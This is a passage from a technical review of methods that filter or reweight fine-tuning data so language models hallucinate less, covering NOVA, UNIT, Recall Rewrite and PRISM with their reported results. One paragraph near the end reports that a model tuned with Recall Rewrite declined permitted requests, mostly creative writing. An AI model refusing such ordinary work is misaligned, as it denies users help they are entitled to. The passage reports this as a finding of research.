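| Written by the base model for factual requests only | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 19.9 and 19.5 |

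Tuning on human-written answers lowered the score on biographies by 8.4 points. Tuning on the model's own answers recovered about half of that loss. The gain was similar on the AlpacaEval requests, but on FAVA neither alternative beat the human answers. Helpfulness hardly declined, with a GPT-4 judge preferring the third version to the one trained on human answers in 51.2% of comparisons.

Length explains some of the difference. The model trained on human answers made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 39 or 40 for the alternatives, and it stated slightly more true facts and many more false ones. FActScore gives the shorter biographies higher scores, as it did with Marta Elling's. Lin and colleagues also sampled ten of the model's own answers for each factual request but used only one human answer, and they did not check which facts in the human answers the model lacked. Unfamiliar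 facts could plausibly have caused the loss, but the experiment does not separate their effect from the effects of style and length.

### Replications and a rival explanation

Later work has mostly confirmed that unfamiliar facts can do harm. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) tests this with LoRA, which tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. Mixing Unknown and HighlyKnown facts taught the model the most new facts but lowered its TruthfulQA scores. Even a small number of unknown facts among many familiar ones could substantially reduce MMLU scores. The tuned models also expressed uncertainty less often and sometimes leaned toward the answers most common in the training data, much as Kang and colleagues' account would predict.

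Researchers disagree about why training on new facts makes models hallucinate. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes much of the harm to forgetting. In its main example, a model learned that Bergadena, an invented place with a city-like name, is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had names like "Loc_fcfb42", learning their locations had no such effect, even with many new facts.

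This result is hard to reconcile with the behavior-cloning argument. If practice in answering without knowledge caused the harm, the coded names should have caused it too, since the model knew nothing about those places either. The result suggests that a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. Two remedies that protect existing knowledge reduced hallucinations, which supports this explanation. One keeps the tuned model's probabilities close to the original's, and the other freezes some of its parameters.

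*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learned new facts, the names in those facts became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also argues that earlier experiments mixed different types of knowledge in training and relied mainly on short questions without supporting documents, so their results may not apply equally to every task.

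The two explanations may both be right, because they account for different errors. Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of facts a model used to know, which interference explains. Behavior cloning explains why a model invents a plot for a series it has never heard of, and Kang and colleagues' relabeling experiments support that directly. Forgetting alone would not explain why changing the unfamiliar answers to "I don't know" made a model decline unfamiliar questions in particular. The two explanations still lead to different practical advice. If interference is the main problem, a developer might keep unfamiliar facts and change the training method, which is why *Stick to What You Know* (2026) treats the forgetting account as an alternative to filtering.

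### Filters that check only whether an answer is correct

Suppose a developer used a perfect fact-checker to filter a training set about penicillin and Marta Elling, a fictional botanist who did not appear in the base model's pretraining data. According to a fictional encyclopedia, Elling died in 1987.

| Training answer | Base model knew the fact? | What training on it encourages | Fact-checker's decision |
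|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | yes | stating what the model knows | keep |
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938 | yes | contradicting what the model knows | remove |
| Elling died in 1987 | no | stating a date without knowing it | keep |
| Elling died in 1978 | no | the same, with a false date | remove |

Removing the second and fourth answers is worthwhile, since wrong answers hurt performance and can make a model less truthful on other topics. But the third answer stays in, and it trains a model that has never heard of Elling to guess, much as the fourth would. A more thorough fact-checker can keep more answers like the third, because it can confirm obscure details that a hurried reader or a weaker judge would doubt. Filters that reward detail or rarity may also favor such answers.

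A confidence filter such as CLEAR has the opposite weakness, since it tends to keep myths that the base model has learned. Catching both problems requires checking whether each answer is true and whether the base model knows it.

The benefit of checking whether the model knows the answers depends on the training. Gekhman and colleagues found almost no benefit from removing unknown answers when training used short facts and stopped early. FLAME reported losses from training on ordinary instruction data with long answers, which can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims, but the cause of those losses is less certain. The check can also be too strict, since models trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 3 points higher than models trained on HighlyKnown facts.

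Researchers can fact-check an answer once and use the result for every model, but they have to test each base model separately to see whether it is familiar with the answer. Filters such as UNIT and NOVA try to do this. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead discourages overconfidence in doubtful claims during training.

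## Filters that keep what the model already knows

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked the model whether each claim in their training data was true and kept only the examples it judged correctly. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, by teaching Google's Flan-PaLM models that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion of it. In each training example, a user agreed or disagreed with a claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the target answer gave the correct verdict. They reasoned that if a model can't tell whether the claim is true, the example only teaches it to agree or disagree at random.

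Wei and colleagues therefore took 100,000 examples, removed the users' opinions, asked each model about the bare claims, and dropped from that model's training set the examples it got wrong. In the test prompts, users endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. A model with 62 billion parameters rejected nearly all of them after filtered training but behaved erratically after unfiltered training. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the false sums in both cases. The researchers suspect that it had passed many of the filter's questions by guessing, which is easy with only two options.

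Most instruction data has no such yes-or-no questions, so later filters have to estimate familiarity from the answers a model writes or the probabilities it assigns.

### How NOVA measures familiarity

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOVA, which scores whole training examples. The base model first writes ten answers to each instruction, with some randomness. NOVA then makes two measurements.

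Internal Consistency Probing checks whether the ten answers agree with one another. It records the model's internal state at the last token of each answer, a list of numbers that roughly represents the answer's meaning. The measure of disagreement is

$$F_{\text{ins}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma+\text{constant}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the ten lists, which describes how they vary around their average. The more the answers differ in meaning, the larger the determinant. A low value suggests that the model knows what it wants to answer.

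Semantic Equivalence Identification measures how often the model's answers match the training answer. NOVA compares the ten answers in pairs, using a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and groups answers that imply each other. It then finds the group that best matches the training answer, and the score is that group's share of the ten answers. If seven answers to the penicillin question say Fleming in 1928, two say Fleming in 1929 and one says Howard Florey in 1940, the training answer "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" scores 0.7. If the model gives ten wrong years for the death of Marta Elling, the fictional botanist, the correct year scores 0.

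NOVA divides the second measure by the first to get a familiarity score. It also scores quality, using a small model trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples to predict how heavily language experts had revised each one. It then ranks the pool by each score, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5, 10 or 15%.

The printed examples show a weakness in the familiarity score, which depends partly on how many acceptable answers a request has. The Alpaca example that ranks highest on familiarity asks for an antonym of "assured" and answers "Doubtful." The lowest-ranked one asks for five songs for a summer party. A model's answers to that request would vary however much it knew about music, because thousands of lists would do. When NOVA adds the quality score, the top example converts a few lines of data into another format, which requires no factual knowledge beyond the format itself.

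### NOVA's results

Si and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and had it write 500 biographies. They compared NOVA with three other quality filters: instruction-following difficulty (IFD), CaR and Nuggets. IFD favors examples whose instruction does little to help the model predict the answer. CaR selects for topic variety and for quality as scored by a trained model. Nuggets keeps examples that, when placed in a model's prompt, help it with other tasks. The LongFact column gives the share of claims that are supported in long answers on many topics, and the MT-Bench column rates how well the model follows instructions.

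| Training data | Biographies, % of claims supported | Claims per biography | LongFact, % supported | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 41.9 | 32.0 | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| IFD, 5% | 46.7 | 39.2 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| CaR, 5% | 46.9 | 41.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Nuggets, 5% | 47.2 | 42.3 | 84.7 | 66.2 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.5 | 33.8 | 87.7 | 64.6 |

NOVA raised the share of supported claims by 8.6 points compared with training on the full pool, without making the biographies shorter or the model worse at following instructions. The share also rose from 42.4% to 50.3% with the original Alpaca data, and from 53.7% to 60.9% with Llama 3 70B and Alpaca-GPT4.

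The comparison with the other filters is less one-sided. Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 17 supported and 17 unsupported claims per biography for NOVA, and 20 supported and 22 unsupported for Nuggets. Nuggets might suit a reader who wants as many facts as possible, but NOVA would be better for someone who can't check the claims.

The study has no random 5% subset for comparison, and none of its filters uses ChatGPT's scores as AlpaGasus does. The missing random subset matters more, because even the three quality filters beat the full pool on biographies by about 5 points, including IFD, which if anything should favor unfamiliar facts. The gains also shrank as the filters kept more data. With 15% of the pool, NOVA scored 46.9 and IFD 42.9. Training on less data may therefore account for more than half of NOVA's advantage over the full pool.

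The ablation, in which Si and colleagues removed parts of NOVA one at a time, gives better evidence for the familiarity score.

| How NOVA ranked the examples | Biographies, % of claims supported | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and quality | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |

Selecting for quality alone barely improved on the full pool's score of 41.9, even though the quality model was trained on expert revisions. Selecting for familiarity alone scored 11.9 points higher than selecting for quality alone, but it cut the MT-Bench score by about a quarter. The ablation doesn't report how many claims the models made, and a model trained on answers like "Doubtful." may well write very short biographies, which would raise its precision regardless of what it knew.

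In a later test, NOVA did not always help. Xu and colleagues applied it to questions from real chatbot users, with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, and used a different quality model. On average across three factual tests, NOVA scored 0.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning with Qwen3 4B and 1.9 points above with Qwen3 8B, but 4.3 points below with Llama 3.1 8B. The tests supplied reference passages, so they measured how well models used a source more than what they could recall. Still, developers can't assume that NOVA's gains will carry over to another pool of data.

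### How UNIT scores single claims

NOVA can only keep or drop a whole example, even though a long answer can contain thirty familiar facts and one obscure one. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) scores each claim separately. For example, one LIMA answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells, which may be familiar to the model even if the reference is not.

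Their method, UNIT, splits an answer into atomic claims and measures the base model's uncertainty about each with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which other researchers had developed to detect hallucinations in a model's own writing. At each token of a claim, the program looks at the words the model considered most likely. A language-inference model sorts them into words that would keep the meaning, words that would contradict it, and words that would make a different kind of statement. The calculation ignores the last group:

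$$\text{CCP}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k\in \text{same}}P(k)}{\sum_{k\in \text{same}}P(k)+\sum_{k\in \text{contradicting}}P(k)},\qquad U(\text{claim})=1-\prod_{x\in\text{claim}}\text{CCP}(x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "Fleming discovered penicillin in". The next word could be "1928" or "London". Both would be true, and "London" doesn't contradict 1928. In the invented figures below, the model's predictions are uncertain only for the year.

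| Claim | Probability of this year | Other years | Other words | CCP at the year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Marta Elling died in 1987 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05 | 0.95 |

UNIT removes every claim whose uncertainty is above the 75th percentile for the dataset. GPT-4o then combines the remaining claims into a new answer. If none remain, the new answer is an apology without any information.

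A percentile cut-off removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or hardly any. At the 75th percentile, the cut-off for the product in the formula was about 0.037 for LIMA's factual questions and 0.0025 for LFRQA, the study's other dataset. The Elling claim, with a product of 0.05, would survive in both, although the model is only guessing among some twenty years. Longer claims also tend to have smaller products because the model could have written something else at more points, so the cut-off removes some claims for being long or detailed.

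CCP works only for factual questions. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates one step of a sum and then correctly builds on its mistake. The second step looks certain even though its result is wrong. They therefore edited only 171 of LIMA's examples, about a sixth, and left the stories, code and mathematics unchanged.

### The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness

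LFRQA contains 14,016 questions from fields such as medicine, finance and technology, with human-written answers. Wu and colleagues tuned two base models on 10, 40, 70 or 100% of it, with and without LIMA added, and with and without UNIT's edits. They measured truthfulness as the share of claims that were true in 500 biographies and in answers about 500 subjects from WildHallucinations. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model tuned only on LIMA, and told it to ignore correctness. A score of 50 means the two models were equally informative. The table gives the results for biographies.

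| Model and data | True claims, original data (%) | True claims, UNIT (%) | Informativeness, original data | Informativeness, UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of LFRQA | 56.54 | 59.71 | 22.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all of LFRQA | 50.15 | 70.54 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of LFRQA and LIMA | 50.97 | 61.27 | 34.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all of LFRQA and LIMA | 46.81 | 64.26 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
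| Qwen2.5 14B, all of LFRQA | 49.55 | 54.40 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, all of LFRQA and LIMA | 44.58 | 49.90 | 36.3 | 44.7 |

UNIT raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons across the two models and two tests. On biographies, the average gain was 14.6 points for Llama and 8.0 for Qwen. These gains came after only three passes through the data, so stopping early does not always prevent the harm, although it nearly did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with short answers.

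Llama's gain came with less informative answers in all 16 of its comparisons. Qwen's answers became more informative in 11 of 16 and less informative in the other 5, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Wu and colleagues suggest that more of the facts in the same data are unfamiliar to a weaker model. This is consistent with the results on unedited data, where Llama's truthfulness fell as it trained on more of LFRQA and Qwen's did not.

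The same experiment measured LIMA's effect on truthfulness, which the LIMA study did not. Adding LIMA to the unedited LFRQA data lowered the share of true claims for both models, at all four sizes and on both tests. On biographies, the share fell by an average of 4.9 points for Llama and 7.5 for Qwen. With 10% of LFRQA, Llama's share of true claims fell from 56.54 to 50.97, while its informativeness rose from 22.1 to 34.7. LIMA made the models less truthful here, although surveys cite it as evidence that curated data makes models more truthful.

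Unfamiliar facts are only one possible reason. LIMA's examples contain 44 claims on average, and LFRQA's contain fewer than 9, so LIMA also trains a model to write longer answers, which by itself tends to lower precision. But length can't explain every result, since adding LIMA made Qwen's biographies less truthful at all four model sizes and also less informative at three.

### Listing doubtful claims after the answer

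A second version of UNIT is meant to avoid the trade-off. It leaves the original answers unchanged and adds a section to each that lists the claims the base model was uncertain about. If there are none, the section expresses confidence in the answer, and if there are more than ten, it expresses doubt about most of the answer. The tuned model should then write full answers and point out which claims it is uncertain about.

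The answers stayed about as truthful and informative as with ordinary training, but the warnings were of little use. Wu and colleagues scored the warnings with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged. Random flagging scores 50%, and the models scored between 49 and 55%. For example, a model would score 54% if it flagged 29% of its false claims and 21% of its true ones, and a reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss most of the errors.

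The models were better at the task they had been trained for, with balanced accuracy between 57 and 72% when the team counted uncertain claims instead of false ones. The main problem is that uncertainty according to CCP is a poor guide to error. Even when the researchers used the actual CCP scores of the tuned model's claims and picked the best cut-off in hindsight, they reached only 57 to 66% for false claims.

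### Whether shorter answers explain the gains

Removing claims shortens the training answers, and a model trained on shorter answers makes fewer claims. It may mention only the best-known facts, in which case its precision would rise even if the filter had removed claims at random. Wu and colleagues do not report how many claims their models made, but two other studies address this objection.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) includes a control for length. The researchers tuned models that could already follow instructions to write biographies, using either text from Wikipedia or biographies the model had written itself. They filtered the claims in three ways:

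- at random;
- by checking them against the person's Wikipedia page;
- with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state as it processes a claim and estimates whether the claim is true.

For each person, every version of the training data kept the same number of claims.

| Source of the training text | Filter | Mistral 7B, % supported | Mistral 7B, claims per answer | Llama 2 7B, % supported | Llama 2 7B, claims per answer |
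|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6 | 63.1 | 31.6 | 78.1 |
| Wikipedia | none needed | 54.9 | 10.1 | 32.9 | 15.5 |
| The model | random | 53.4 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| The model | Wikipedia page | 69.5 | 11.2 | 60.5 | 13.2 |
| The model | probe | 76.6 | 10.5 | 65.9 | 12.7 |

The objection is partly right. Random removal produced about half of the total gain for Mistral and about a third for Llama 2, with far fewer claims per answer. But filtering with the probe added another 23 or 24 points at a similar answer length, so it matters which claims the filter keeps.

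The probe also beat the Wikipedia check by 0.1 to 7.9 points for all three models and all three subjects in the study (biographies, plots and medical terms), although the data it selected contained more errors. One possible reason is that the claims only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed. "She was a botanist" is easier to get right than "She catalogued the mosses of Svalbard", and both count as one claim. The length control does not correct for this difference.

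*Stick to What You Know* tests several methods on the same 3,468 OpenAssistant requests with volunteers' answers. It also introduces Recall Rewrite, which tests whether the base model knows each claim in a training answer. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. After tuning on each version of the data, Qwen3 4B wrote 500 biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

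| Training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | % supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0 |
| Written by the base model (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0 |
| Edited by UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1 |
| Edited by Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2 |

UNIT removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones, which is an improvement and not just a shift toward caution. Recall Rewrite removed far more unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones, and the model declined to write about half of the people. Most of these refusals were sensible, since they almost always concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. Recall Rewrite looks even better on FActScore, at 76.4 against 34.1 for the original answers, because this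 study counts a refusal as a perfect biography.

Another experiment in the paper isolates familiarity better than any of these comparisons. The researchers kept the requests, the number of examples and the number of refusals the same, and varied only the share of factual claims in the answers that were known.

| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies declined | Supported claims | % supported |
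|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |

The model trained only on known claims was the most precise even though its training answers were the longest, so shorter training answers can't explain the gain. Training on half unknown claims lowered precision about as much as training on all unknown claims. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse when asked about unfamiliar people. The test covers one small model and one pool, so it needs repeating, but it strongly supports the behavior-cloning account.

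### Errors the model believes

Like the confidence filter CLEAR, NOVA and UNIT tend to keep a false answer if the base model has learned the same mistake.

How much this matters depends on the test. It seems to matter little for biographies, since the data selected by the probe contained more errors than the Wikipedia-checked data but still led to more accurate models. Shared errors should matter most on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. In *Stick to What You Know*, the multiple-choice score was 54.4 with the original answers, 52.6 with UNIT and 55.5 with Recall Rewrite. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The same edits raised biography precision by 9 and 20 points but barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that the surveys cite.

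Checking claims against outside evidence as well would catch some shared errors. *Stick to What You Know* tries this by having the base model write the answers and keeping only the claims that Wikipedia supports. This method scored 42.3% on biographies, better than the original answers but no better than UNIT.

### A new filter for every model, and no new facts

Each new base model needs its own filtering run, which can take a lot of computation. For Alpaca's 52,002 instructions, NOVA needs more than half a million sampled answers. Recall Rewrite needs ten answers for every factual claim, and a stronger model to write the questions and judge the replies. Its developers describe it as more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large datasets. UNIT needs less computation because it uses the base model's probabilities instead of sampling answers, though it still uses other models to extract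 claims and rewrite the text.

These filters remove the facts a model lacks, so training on the filtered data cannot teach it anything new. If a hospital wanted a model to learn its procedures, the filter would delete them from the training data. *Stick to What You Know* recommends retrieval, in which the model receives documents along with the question, or further pretraining on a large amount of text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* adds that a model with no knowledge of a field would learn to decline every question about it. The paper also warns that if a model knows less about people of some genders or races, filtered training may teach it to decline requests for their biographies more often.

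Refusals can spread to requests that need no facts. After Recall Rewrite, Qwen3 4B declined 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of the declined prompts asked for creative writing.

### Changing the training objective

Some researchers keep the unfamiliar facts in the data and change how the model learns from them. PRISM, from Xu and colleagues, starts with a risk score for each sentence in a training answer, which is higher when the facts in it have weaker support. A sentence that depends on a risky earlier sentence inherits its risk. PRISM then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

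$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t-\alpha_t\ln(1-p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the target token, $\alpha_t$ is the risk, $N$ is the number of tokens that state facts, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Ordinary training pushes $p_t$ toward 1, but the penalty grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1, so the model learns the token without becoming fully confident in it.

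PRISM applies the penalty only if the target token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is reduced in proportion to the risk. Suppose the target is 1987, the model gives it a probability of 0.60, and the risk is 0.3. The reduction lowers 0.60 to 0.42 and raises the total for all other tokens from 0.40 to 0.58. The penalty applies if the runner-up started at 0.20, since it would rise only to 0.29, but not if it started at 0.35, since it would rise to 0.51 and overtake the target.

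This rule limits what PRISM can do about unfamiliar facts. A model with no knowledge of Marta Elling doesn't initially favor 1987, so training teaches it the year as usual, and the penalty starts only once the model favors that year. PRISM therefore curbs overconfidence but still trains the model to give an answer it has no basis for.

PRISM's gains were modest. On the three factual tests that Xu and colleagues used for NOVA, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 points with Qwen3 4B, 2.8 with Qwen3 8B and 1.4 with Llama 3.1 8B. Its average on general tests also rose slightly with each model. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance, because Qwen3 4B's factual average ranged from 73.65 to 74.49 depending on the penalty strength, while ordinary training gave 74.01.

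*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to write an answer, question it and judge whether it is correct. Stages that contain hallucinated answers remain in the text, but the loss excludes them, so the model is trained to check false statements without being trained to make them.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes much of the harm to forgetting and proposes two remedies, neither of which requires finding out which facts the model knows. The researchers also tested them on ordinary instruction data, tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tracking its accuracy on facts that were not in the training set. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard training, 1.7 points when they kept the tuned model's probabilities close to the original's, and 0.9 points when they froze some of the parameters. On AlpacaEval, which measures preferences,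 the first remedy did slightly better than standard training and the second did slightly worse.

Developers can also add data. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal information, unsafe answers and duplicates, and adding examples that teach the model to hedge, decline to answer or attribute statements to the text it has been given. According to the report, the added examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores.
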